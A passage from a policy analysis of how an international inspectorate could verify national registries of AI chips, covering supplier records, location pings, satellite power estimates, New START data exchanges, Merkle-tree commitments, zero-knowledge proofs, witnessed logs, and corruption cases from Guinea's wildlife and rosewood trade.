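China shows how large this gap could be. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's shipments of Ascend AI chips at 507,000 in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025, with the Chinese company SMIC making them in volume. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The two 2025 figures may not count the same things, but they differ by about 600,000, twelve times the number State A wants to hide. Comparing a declaration with estimates this rough would not reveal 50,000 missing chips.

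Production is also growing. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will still produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This gap is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about China secretly overtaking the United States, but much less so for an inspectorate looking for a single forbidden training run.

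Domestically made chips can still leave indirect evidence abroad if the factory depends on foreign supplies. Baker suggests monitoring the factory's suppliers as well as checking its own purchases. High-bandwidth memory seems the best supply to monitor, because Huawei's output is limited mainly by a shortage of it. If State A bought enough foreign memory for 300,000 chips and declared 250,000, inspectors could ask what had happened to the memory for the other 50,000.

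This evidence may not last. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese manufacturers increase production. Export controls also restrict legal sales of this memory to China, so inspectors have few supplier records to compare. If an agreement reopened some of those sales in return for full reporting, inspectors would have more records, but the United States would give up part of its lead.

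### How this looks from China

For China, most of the outside evidence would come from the United States, its main rival, or from Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. If those companies recorded 700,000 chips shipped to China and China had registered 660,000, Beijing could reply that the suppliers had exaggerated. The mismatch alone would not show which record was wrong, but payment, freight and insurance records from other countries could help to establish that.

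China would have even more trouble checking the United States, where about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up, according to Epoch AI. American imports from Taiwan have a foreign seller, but Taiwan depends on American military support, and China would probably doubt that a Taiwanese company would expose an American omission. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between where a supplier has its headquarters and where production takes place, and cautions that neither alone establishes government control. An inspectorate would have to judge each supplier's independence separately, and could ask South Korean memory makers for figures to compare with TSMC's.

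Having every supplier report to the international body in the same form would be fairer, and probably easier to negotiate. The body could then check the accounts of governments whose countries import Huawei chips against Huawei's export records, just as it could check China's account against Nvidia's. Export records would not cover the chips that each country makes and keeps. To verify those, China and the United States would both have to accept inspectors in their factories.

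China also distrusts technical checks built into American chips. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over allegations that the company's chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied building in any such back door.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compared five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, *ping-based location verification*, met all four criteria.

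In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away:

*300 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km*

Several servers in different places can narrow down a chip's location by timing its replies. Someone who controls the chip can delay its replies to make it seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the method is therefore harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise, and recommends combining it with a chip registry.

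The CSET researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In none of them did physical inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than pings. But the simulations were about enforcing American export controls, where the usual cheat is a smuggler. A government has other options:

| Part of the check | What State A could do |
|---|---|
| Secret key in an imported chip | Extract it and use another device at the declared site to answer |
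| Secret key in a home-made chip | Keep a copy from the factory |
| Network | Slow down or block replies, and blame a fault |
| Timing server in State A | Seize it or tamper with its clock |
| Data centre operator | Order it to switch the chip off and report it as broken |

Extracting keys may be realistic for a state with good laboratories. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, which fall far short of showing that it would work for a million chips whose owner was trying to defeat it. Blocked replies are easier to deal with, because an agreement can treat prolonged silence as grounds for an inspection.

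Copying serial numbers is an older trick that a check of the key would catch. In written testimony to a US House committee, Allen cited a news investigation into smugglers who learned of a coming inspection and copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

Precision is a more basic problem for an international registry. Export officials mostly want to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, so locating it to within several hundred kilometres is often good enough. But State A could move 50,000 chips from a declared data centre to a secret one 50 km away and still pass that check. To detect the move, the inspectorate would need timing servers very close to the declared sites, and therefore on State A's territory.

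Nvidia has now gone further than any agreement between governments. Around 1 December 2026 it announced that "neoclouds", cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool if they were outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department. This could make it harder to divert chips through third countries, where supplier records have done worst. But the requirement does not cover other manufacturers' chips, and China would be unlikely to accept evidence collected for US audits as neutral.

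A chip can also be at its registered location while someone else uses it remotely. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely in this way probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. McGuire notes that new American rules prohibit large-scale rentals of this kind. A registry could detect these rentals only if cloud companies also reported who their customers were.

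### Satellites and electricity

State A can leave 50,000 chips out of its records, but it still has to power and cool them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the computing equipment in a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts and provides as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. The estimate relies partly on satellite images and a model of how much power the visible cooling equipment can handle. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 50,000 chips as fast as H100s would need about 105 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 90,000 American homes.

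A single building with that demand would be hard to hide because it would need a large electricity supply and give off heat that infrared satellites can detect. Baker mentions a simpler sign used in looking for nuclear plants, a roof where snow does not settle. Ten buildings of about 10 megawatts each would be much harder to notice, especially among factories. State A would also control the electricity company's records, so outsiders would have to rely on what they could see and on foreign sales of transformers and cooling equipment.

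Satellite images are also a poor way to count chips. The Horinger estimate depends on assumptions about which chips are inside, and draws on Huawei's own disclosures. If State A put 5,000 extra chips in each of ten large declared data centres, a satellite analyst would probably not notice. Inspectors inside those buildings could, so the two methods can detect chips hidden in different places.

Power estimates may be even more useful for checking a supplier's customers. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. Anyone who compared these figures could have asked where the company planned to run the servers.

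Finished AI models may also contain evidence. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, November 2026) reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models. This method works only for models that outsiders can examine.

### Tips from intelligence agencies

The IAEA has found undeclared nuclear facilities mainly through tips from others. Baker counted four states where it investigated such facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only prompt. In Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers after the Gulf War. The IAEA's normal procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four cases.

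This evidence comes from only four cases, and almost all of it concerns states that had not accepted the Additional Protocol. Some of the history is also uncertain. Many people believe that an Iranian dissident group exposed Iran's first two secret sites, but Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. Still, experts seem to agree that intelligence agencies are irreplaceable. They can recruit spies and intercept messages, which an international inspectorate cannot do without losing its members' trust.

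Intelligence agencies work for governments, which choose what to share. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's secret reactor only after Israel had bombed it, when there was much less left to inspect. A chip inspectorate would probably get a lot of information about China from the United States, but almost none about undeclared American chips unless China or Russia provided it.

Tips can also be wrong or fabricated. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA was able to establish quickly that they were forgeries because it had the documents themselves. But to protect their sources, intelligence agencies often pass on only a conclusion. The accused government can then dismiss the tip as disinformation, and the inspectorate has no evidence to show in reply.

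An inspectorate should treat a tip as a reason to investigate, never as a finding. It can buy its own satellite images, ask other governments what they know, and compare the suspected site with supplier and customs records. If these checks do not resolve the suspicion, it can ask for a challenge inspection.

Secrecy may prevent even that. ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's computing power, but an international body cannot use an estimate that is kept secret. If an agency learned of State A's 50,000 chips from one well-placed official, its government might protect the official rather than inform the inspectorate. The inspectorate would then keep certifying State A's account while State A's rivals acted on the belief that it was false.

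## Copies and cryptographic commitments that stop a host rewriting its records

Supplier records and satellite images can contradict a false entry when a state makes it. They help less if the state can later change a true entry. The simple remedy is for rival states to hold copies of each other's records.

If State A registers all its chips honestly this year and next year backdates the scrapping of 50,000, a copy kept by a rival, State B, will still list them as working. Keeping such copies costs almost nothing, because a register of a million chips, at 500 bytes an entry, takes up 500 megabytes and fits on a memory stick.

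If State A accuses State B of altering the copy, a digital signature settles the dispute. State A signs each version of the register with a key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If State B changed even one entry, the signature would no longer match the file.

### What the United States and Russia told each other

The United States and Russia exchanged records of their nuclear forces for twelve years under the New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains how the exchange worked. Each side gave the other a database within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and updated it every six months. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier. Its owner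 chose the identifier and how to mark it, but could not change the identifier after reporting it. If a missile was inside a sealed canister, the owner had to repeat the identifier on the outside, where inspectors could read it.

Between updates, each side notified the other of changes. It had five days to report removing a missile from its launcher, and it gave 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, leaving the other side time to watch by satellite. By 1 February 2023 the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notifications, or nearly six a day, and carried out 328 inspections, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

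Under New START, inspectors checked only a small sample of missiles. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year. If one missile in 20 had carried more warheads than declared, ten random picks would have had about a 40% chance of including one (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). Even so, the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) argues that the risk of detection could itself deter false declarations.

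A chip agreement could also copy the treaty's sensible rule on secrecy. Either side could publish the other's total numbers, but it needed the other's agreement to publish coordinates, identifiers or site plans.

The exchange broke down in stages. Both countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and retaliated by withholding its own data update in March and its notifications from June, according to the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

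The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. FAS's *The Aftermath* notes that this left the two countries without a binding limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Six months later they were not holding talks on a replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

The United States still has its copies of Russia's declarations, which Russia cannot alter, but they are out of date. The last declaration, in September 2022, gave 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The US State Department was confident that Russia had not gone far above the limit in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Without new declarations, the department had no current figure to check.

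State B's copy of a chip register would go out of date if State A stopped sending updates. State B would still know the serial numbers and last declared sites of a million chips, which would help if any of them turned up elsewhere, but it would know nothing about the chips State A had made since.

### Fixing a list without handing it over

Copies work only if a state agrees to hand them over, and some states will refuse because a list of sensitive sites is also a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) addresses this problem for North Korea. The United States wanted a full declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of talks, but if the talks then failed, it would still have the list. The paper's solution lets a state fix the contents of its declaration on the first day and reveal them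 piece by piece.

A cryptographic commitment relies on a *hash function*, a public calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, an American standard, gives a 32-byte hash whether the file is one word or a whole chip register. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit gives a completely different hash.

A good hash function also makes it infeasible to work back from a hash to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error for a 32-byte hash would take about 2^128 attempts, or around ten trillion years on a machine that made a billion billion attempts a second.

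A plain hash doesn't hide a short entry, however, because people can guess what it says. If State B had a list of 10,000 buildings that might be secret data centres, it could hash an entry for each address and see whether any matched State A's code. State A therefore adds a long random number to the entry before hashing it, and keeps that number secret until it wants to reveal the entry. The resulting code is a *cryptographic commitment*. It hides the entry from State B and prevents State A from later producing a different entry that fits the same code.

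State A could commit to its entire register with a single hash, but it would then have to reveal the entire register to prove anything about one chip. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by hashing the entries in pairs. Take a register of four chips, whose commitments are h1, h2, h3 and h4:

*p = hash of h1 and h2*

*q = hash of h3 and h4*

*root = hash of p and q*

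State A publishes only the root. To prove later that chip 4 was on the register, it gives an inspector chip 4's entry, the random number for that entry, h3 and p. The inspector calculates h4 from the entry and its random number, then q from h3 and h4, and finally the root from p and q. If the result matches the published root, chip 4 was on the register when State A published the root. The inspector learns nothing about the other three chips.

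Each further level of hashing doubles the number of chips that the tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for State A's million chips, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. A proof for one chip needs one extra hash per level:

*20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes*

The 32-byte root is short enough to print in a newspaper, and it commits State A to every entry in the register. A proof about any one chip is about as long as a short paragraph. If State A changes a single entry, the root changes too. State A can still publish a new root with a new date, as it would for any honest update, but it can't pretend that the new entry was there all along.

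A simple Merkle tree would let State A enter the same chip twice, once as working and once as scrapped, and later reveal whichever entry suited it. The agreement could prevent this by giving every possible serial number its own fixed place in the tree. State A would then have only one entry to reveal for each chip, and it could prove that a chip was not on the register by showing that its place was empty. The tree would have to be taller because most serial numbers would be unused, but not much taller. Forty levels would cover a trillion serial numbers, and a proof would take 1,280 bytes.

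### A grid over North Korea

Philippe and colleagues give each place on a map its own position in the tree. They lay a grid over North Korea, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude between 37.5° and 43.5° north and 124° and 131° east:

*(6 × 60) × (7 × 60) = 151,200 points*

Neighbouring points are less than 2 km apart. For each point, North Korea would commit either to the details of a nuclear site there or to the statement that there is none. It would probably have only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the points would have no site, but outsiders could not tell which. North Korea would then publish the root, which commits it to the entire declaration and is short enough for its diplomats to bring to the talks on a slip of paper.

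Each site's entry has layers that North Korea can open at different times. The outer layer gives the site's type, coordinates and status, and contains a commitment to an inner layer. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site, and North Korea might not open it until just before an inspection. The outer layer also includes a random number supplied by the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving the number.

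North Korea would also agree to freeze production and not to move anything between sites, and satellites would monitor for movements. It would then open the entry for one site at a time, and inspectors would visit that site to check that the entry was true. If the talks collapsed halfway, the United States would know only about the sites whose entries had been opened.

Inspectors learn more from site visits when they choose the sites. Suppose North Korea declares 150 sites and lies about 15 of them. If it decides the order of visits, it can open 50 honestly declared sites first, and the inspectors will have learned nothing about the rest. If the inspectors instead choose 50 at random from a numbered list that hides the addresses, they have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one of the 15. North Korea would presumably prefer to choose the order itself and start with sites the United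 States already knew about.

The grid is most useful when somebody suspects an undeclared site. The United States would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether it had declared a site there. If it had, inspectors could wait until that site's turn came, but if it had not, a special inspection would have to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure would give North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start.

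This argument seems right for sites that the United States has some chance of finding, but it has little force for sites that nobody suspects. An agreement would also have to limit the number of questions, because the United States could otherwise ask about all 151,200 points and get the map that North Korea had refused to hand over. North Korea also learns from each question which places American intelligence is watching.

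For a chip registry, the same design would let State A keep the addresses of its data centres secret until an inspection was due. If State B suspected a warehouse, State A would have to prove whether the warehouse was on its list, and could not add it then and claim to have declared it months earlier. Syria repeatedly amended its chemical weapons declaration as inspectors found problems with it. A commitment would have let Syria keep its sites secret and still amend its declaration, but not pass off an amendment as part of the original.

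### A passport for every warhead

North Korea's declaration would describe one moment, and the plan depends on nothing moving afterwards. Chips move, so a registry needs a way to track them. Perry and Zhukov (2025) designed and tested a tracking method for American and Russian warheads in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*.

In their system, each warhead has a "passport", a series of entries that its owner keeps secret. Whenever the owner moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead, it adds an entry with the time, the place, the operation, the staff responsible and the identity of certain parts, and immediately sends the other country a commitment to that entry. Each entry also contains the commitment to the previous one. If Russia altered an entry from 2027, it would no longer match the commitment recorded in the next entry. To hide this, Russia would have to change every later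 entry as well, but the United States would already have the commitments to all of them.

By themselves, these commitments would show only that something had happened to some warhead. Perry and Zhukov therefore have the owner send a *zero-knowledge proof* with each commitment, which lets the owner convince others that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.

A well-known example involves a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who suspects that the two are identical. The friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees colours can always tell, while someone guessing would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

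The proofs in the warhead system need no such conversation. The two countries first translate the treaty's rules into about 23 million equations. The owner then proves that it knows a hidden entry that satisfies all of them. The rules require, for example, that times run forwards, that locations come from an agreed list, that dismantling happens only at certain plants, and that journeys take a plausible time. In one of the paper's examples, Russia has between 72 and 80 hours to move a warhead by rail from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-on-Amur, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia then can't produce the normal proof, so it has to flag an exception and explain it.

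At agreed intervals, each country can also make *data challenges*. It picks some of the commitments it has received and asks to see certain parts of the entries behind them. If Russia asked about one American commitment, it might learn that the entry recorded maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas and find out which earlier commitment concerned the same warhead. The United States could keep the rest of the entry secret.

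Neither country would trust a hash function that the other had chosen, in case it contained a hidden weakness. The system therefore hashes everything with both the American SHA-256 and the Russian GOST R 34.11-94, and joins the two results. To rewrite an entry undetected, a cheat would have to find a replacement that gave the same result under both functions. This protects well against rewriting but less well against disclosure, because the combined code would leak any information about an entry that either function leaked. Philippe and colleagues suggest more complex combinations that keep both protections as long as one of the functions is sound.

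Researchers have broken hash functions that people once trusted. They produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older American standard, as experts had expected for years. If State A privately discovered a way to do this with the hash function used in a chip agreement, it could prepare two versions of an entry in advance and reveal whichever it preferred. Members should therefore be able to renew old commitments with a newer function before the old one fails.

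Perry and Zhukov built a working prototype and measured it on rented cloud computers:

| Step | Average result |
|---|---|
| Preparing and generating a zero-knowledge proof | About 37 minutes |
| Checking that proof | Under 25 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 384 bytes |
| Making a commitment | 157 milliseconds |
| Storage for 10,000 updates a day over 30 years | About 22.3 gigabytes |

The country that makes an update does the only slow step. If each of State A's million chips needed two updates a year, State A would have to produce about 5,500 proofs a day, which would keep about 140 such computers busy. That would be a minor expense for a country with a million AI chips. A newer kind of hash function designed for these proofs would greatly reduce the work, although governments might be slower to trust it.

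The set-up is a bigger concern than the running costs. This type of proof depends on public numbers generated from secret values at the start, and anyone who kept those values could forge proofs. The countries would have to generate the numbers together, so that a forger would need every participant's secret.

A chip registry should also disclose the total number of chips, even though the warhead system hides the number of warheads. If State A hid its total, nobody could compare it with what foreign suppliers had shipped.

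### One register for every reader

A published root is useful only if everyone has the same one. State A could send the countries that sell it chips a root for a register listing all 700,000 imported chips, and send the inspectorate a root for a register that leaves out 50,000 of them. Each reader's proofs would still verify against the root it received.

Website security has had a similar problem. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates, including one for Google. Engineers at Google then developed *Certificate Transparency*, in which certificates go into public logs built as Merkle trees. Major browsers now reject most certificates that lack evidence of logging.

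These logs are append-only, so the operator can add entries but not change or remove them. Whenever a log grows, its operator publishes a new root and can prove, with at most a few dozen hashes, that the new tree contains all of the old one. A reader who kept yesterday's root can therefore check that nobody has rewritten the log since.

The host could still keep two logs, each growing properly, and show them to different sets of readers. Readers can catch this by comparing roots, but they may not know one another or may not bother. Some newer logs therefore use *witnesses*, independent organisations that each remember the last root they saw and sign a new one only if the new tree extends the old. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

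Suppose a chip registry had nine witnesses in different countries, and readers required seven signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 14 signatures between them, and with only nine witnesses at least five would have to sign both:

*7 + 7 − 9 = 5*

If seven of nine witnesses must sign the register, State A would have to corrupt five of them to show different versions to different readers. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but also makes the registry easier to block. Under the seven-signature rule, any three witnesses could block it by refusing to sign. If only five signatures were required, blocking it would take five witnesses, but a single dishonest witness might be enough to let State A show two versions. For rivals who expect each other to be obstructive, a threshold between the two is probably best.

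Witnesses would also make it easier to date a change. In the Moscow laboratory case, experts had to search deleted disk space to show that someone had replaced the database in January 2019. If outside witnesses had signed a daily root since 2012, anyone could have found the first day on which the database stopped matching. The athletes' results could have stayed confidential, because a witness sees only hashes.

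Certificate Transparency has helped expose false entries as well as protecting true ones. In 2015 Google found logged certificates for its own website that it had never requested, and traced them to Symantec, another certificate authority. Google could spot them because it knew which certificates it had requested. Foreign chip sellers could likewise check State A's import records against their own sales, but no outsider could do this for the chips that State A makes at home.

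### Signatures from the chips themselves

Until now every entry has come from a person or a company, but some could come from the chips. Ansari explains that Nvidia's H100 already has secret keys fused into it during manufacture and can produce signed reports about its own state. Every month, an inspectorate could send a new random number to each chip on the register and require the chip to sign it. Because the number is new each time, an operator could not record a signature in advance and replay it.

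This would make two kinds of falsification harder. State A could not claim that 50,000 chips were still in a data centre after moving them somewhere without a connection to the inspectorate, because the chips would stop answering. It would also risk exposure if it recorded working chips as scrapped, since any later signature from one of them would prove the entry false. If the signatures went straight into the witnessed log, an operator could not invent a year of them just before an inspection.

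But State A could copy or extract the keys, a weakness that location checks share. Ansari describes a long history of successful attacks on secure areas in ordinary processors, and judges that today's chips are still far from able to resist a government with physical access to them. Ansari argues that an agreement should aim for chips that show signs of tampering, because tamper-proof chips are unrealistic. This aim makes sense only if inspectors can examine the chips afterwards.

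Nobody would know to send a random number to a chip that State A had never registered. Signatures could help with such chips only if chips could not work until they were registered. Ansari describes schemes in which a chip needs regular digital permission to run, including one that would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its permission expired. This would be a powerful check on imported chips, because State A would gain little by leaving them off the register, but State A could make some of its own chips without the restriction. Ansari also cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough.

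### An unalterable record of a false statement

Commitments, witnesses and zero-knowledge proofs fix what a state said, but they don't test whether it was true. If State A commits to a register of 950,000 chips and leaves out 50,000, every proof it gives will still be valid, and the zero-knowledge proofs will correctly show that each of the 950,000 entries follows the rules.

A commitment forces State A to decide on any false entries before it knows which data centres the inspectors will ask about or which of its statements foreign governments can disprove. With an ordinary database, it could wait to find out and then adjust its records to fit. Once it has committed, it can't quietly correct an entry that a seller's records or a defector later contradicts. Members should therefore demand the first commitment early, before anyone has announced an inspection plan or compared the register with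 supplier records.

Honest states will also need to add dated corrections, but an inspectorate could learn from their timing. Corrections made at random times suggest clerical carelessness. If they always follow a foreign accusation, the state may be changing its records to hide something.

### The cost of a second set of books

Perry and Zhukov's answer to the problem of false data is to take the commitments straight from the internal databases that the United States and Russia already use to track their warheads, called DIAMONDS and AICMS. They argue that both countries have strong reasons to keep these accurate, since an error could mean a lost or stolen warhead. A country that kept a fake second database would also risk exposure, because foreign satellites and intercepted messages might reveal that it didn't match what was happening.

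The first half of this argument is convincing. No government wants to lose track of a nuclear weapon, so it has a good reason to keep an accurate database. But it could keep that database to itself and compute the cryptographic commitments for the treaty from an edited copy.

The argument depends on how hard it is to maintain a second set of records, which varies with the kind of lie. Suppose State A registers 50,000 chips at a data centre but secretly uses them elsewhere. It has to invent a history for each chip, including repairs, moves and eventual scrapping. These records must follow the treaty's rules and agree with the true entries for the staff, lorries and buildings involved. If the chips have to sign monthly reports, State A also needs working keys. It must keep this up for years, and every data challenge could expose a mistake. Perry and Zhukov's argument applies quite well to this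 case.

The argument that false records are hard to keep consistent applies poorly to chips that State A never registered. These chips have no registry entries, so State A doesn't have to invent any or make them agree with other records. It only needs a private inventory of the 50,000 chips, which is easy to keep.

A government might also tolerate sloppier secret records for chips than for warheads, because a missing warhead could destroy a city, while a missing chip costs its owner perhaps $40,000. Foreign intelligence agencies have watched nuclear bases for decades, but they would struggle to tell a van full of chips from any other van. And some governments keep a second set of books even when it is awkward. The Moscow laboratory, for example, reported false results to an international database for about four years.

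An agreement could make omission harder by requiring commitments from other sources as well as the registrar's database. A chip factory tests every chip before selling it, and its test machines record the results. If those machines sent a commitment to a witnessed log every hour, State A could no longer hide 50,000 chips just by leaving them out of the registry. It would also have to remove them from the test records within the hour, and keep the edited records consistent with the factory's output of faulty chips, its use of materials and its working hours. Repair workshops and electricity meters could send commitments in the same way. Inspectors would have to install the connections themselves and check that every test machine had one. State A might still build a second production line that inspectors never saw, but in an advanced chip factory that would be much harder to hide than a missing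 database entry.

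## Compromised officials and inspectorate staff

An official who falsifies a chip registry may have taken a bribe or may be following the government's orders, and the false entry looks the same either way. Governments have well-tested controls against bribery, such as separating duties, auditing records and prosecuting offenders, but these controls depend on the government wanting to catch the culprit.

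According to an early American account quoted in Kikuchi's *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (2017), the US government presumed that the staff of nuclear plants would follow national policy. It therefore expected any theft within a country to be small and to involve only a few people. An international inspectorate can't presume this, because plant staff who divert material may be following national policy.

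### Four posts in a captured registry

Suppose someone wants to record a false export of chips from State A. The data centre manager has to release the chips on paper, a customs officer has to stamp them, the registrar has to enter the export, and the official who deals with the inspectors has to vouch for it. If a smuggler had to bribe all four, and each independently had a 20% chance of accepting, the scheme would rarely work:

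*0.2^4 = 0.0016, or about one chance in 600*

A fifth signature would cut the chance to about one in 3,000. But if State A's government gives the order, all five signatories will probably obey. In that case, extra signatures help only by adding people who might reveal the order.

| Post | What a corrupt official could do | What could catch a bribed official | What could still work if the state gave the order |
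|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Mark working chips as scrapped | An audit against scrapping certificates | An older copy held abroad |
| Customs officer | Let chips in unrecorded, or stamp false exports | A second search, or the importer's tax records | The foreign seller's or buyer's records |
| Data centre manager | Lend chips to a secret project and report them as broken | The company's auditors | Foreign inspectors who ask to see the broken chips |
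| Liaison with inspectors | Tell sites which rooms and chips inspectors will check | A police investigation into the leak | Inspectors who choose after they arrive |

Customs officers are probably the most exposed to bribery. At $40,000 a chip, a shipment of 1,000 is worth $40 million, so a smuggler could offer an officer many years' pay for a small fraction of the shipment's value. Trade figures can't show how often this happens, because a discrepancy like the one between China's and Malaysia's records of their server trade would look the same whether smugglers bribed customs officers or deceived them.

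The liaison official who arranges the inspectors' visas, transport and access could learn of inspections in advance. A company might bribe the official to warn it, but a dishonest government could order the official to warn every site in the country.

### Ape permits and rosewood in Guinea

CITES, the convention that regulates international trade in endangered species, relies on national record-keepers. Each member names an authority that decides whether an export is legal and issues the permit. Mongabay's *Calls for CITES to address the corruption fueling the illegal wildlife* (2016) reports that Guinea officially exported at least 104 chimpanzees and 10 gorillas to China as captive-bred animals between 2007 and 2011. The animals were wild, and Africa Geographic notes that Guinea had no captive-breeding centres.

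Matching Guinea's exports with China's imports would not have exposed this fraud, because the apes did go to China but were falsely described. Anyone could have checked the description by asking where the breeding centre was, but the importing side had little reason to ask. A chip registry has the same weakness if a buyer and a seller both gain from describing a restricted chip as an exempt one.

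Ansoumane Doumbouya, the head of Guinea's CITES wildlife-trade office, sold permits for up to $3,000 for a chimpanzee and $5,000 for a gorilla, according to *Presidential pardon* (2017) by the campaign group Free the Apes. He kept signing old blank permits after he lost the job. The authorities arrested him in August 2015 after an undercover investigation that involved INTERPOL (Mongabay, 2015). A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

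Accounts of what happened next differ. Free the Apes reports that Guinea's president pardoned Doumbouya while his appeal was still pending, although Guinean law allows a pardon only once a case is over. The group took this as a sign that corruption reached the highest office. The CITES secretariat's *Application of Article XIII in Guinea* (2019) reports that one of the main offenders served 12 of the 18 months, and that several people in Guinea described the early release as part of a routine round of pardons and possibly a mistake. Neither account proves that the president had wanted the permits sold, but a government that lets bribed officials off lightly will get some of the same results as one that orders officials to break the rules.

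Guinea had adopted one of the standard remedies in 2013, when it decreed that every permit needed two signatures. The secretariat asked to see the permits issued in 2018 and received five, all for biological samples from chimpanzees, and each had only one signature. Even so, everyone the secretariat consulted in 2019, including campaign groups, thought permit fraud had stopped.

A much larger fraud followed. CITES members had suspended commercial trade with Guinea in 2013, but in 2021 they let it export up to 14,000 cubic metres of rosewood from an old stockpile. Guinea counted 12,882 cubic metres in its own inventory. A commission of five state agencies oversaw the export: the forestry directorate issued the certificates, the timber office handled the revenue, customs sealed the containers, the gendarmerie guarded them, and the local INTERPOL bureau was there to prevent fraud. Guinea also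 bought security paper and stamps, and kept the two-signature rule.

The secretariat visited in October 2023 and found the yards almost empty. According to CITES's *Application of Article XIII in Guinea* (2023), officials had issued more than 350 certificates for over 20,000 cubic metres of wood. They claimed to have cancelled many of these but never produced a list. A senior ministry official confirmed that the state timber office had sent 510 containers to China without any CITES documents. The commission argued, without offering evidence, that the inventory had been too low. In photographs from Chinese customs, some logs were grey or almost black, while others were reddish and looked more recently cut.

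The secretariat got its best evidence from outside Guinea's government. The shipping company disclosed that it had loaded over 1,200 containers, or about 20,400 cubic metres, and China had kept copies of the certificates. This is encouraging for the use of supplier and transport records. Five Guinean agencies together failed to keep the exports within the limit, which counts against any plan that relies on several agencies of one state to watch each other.

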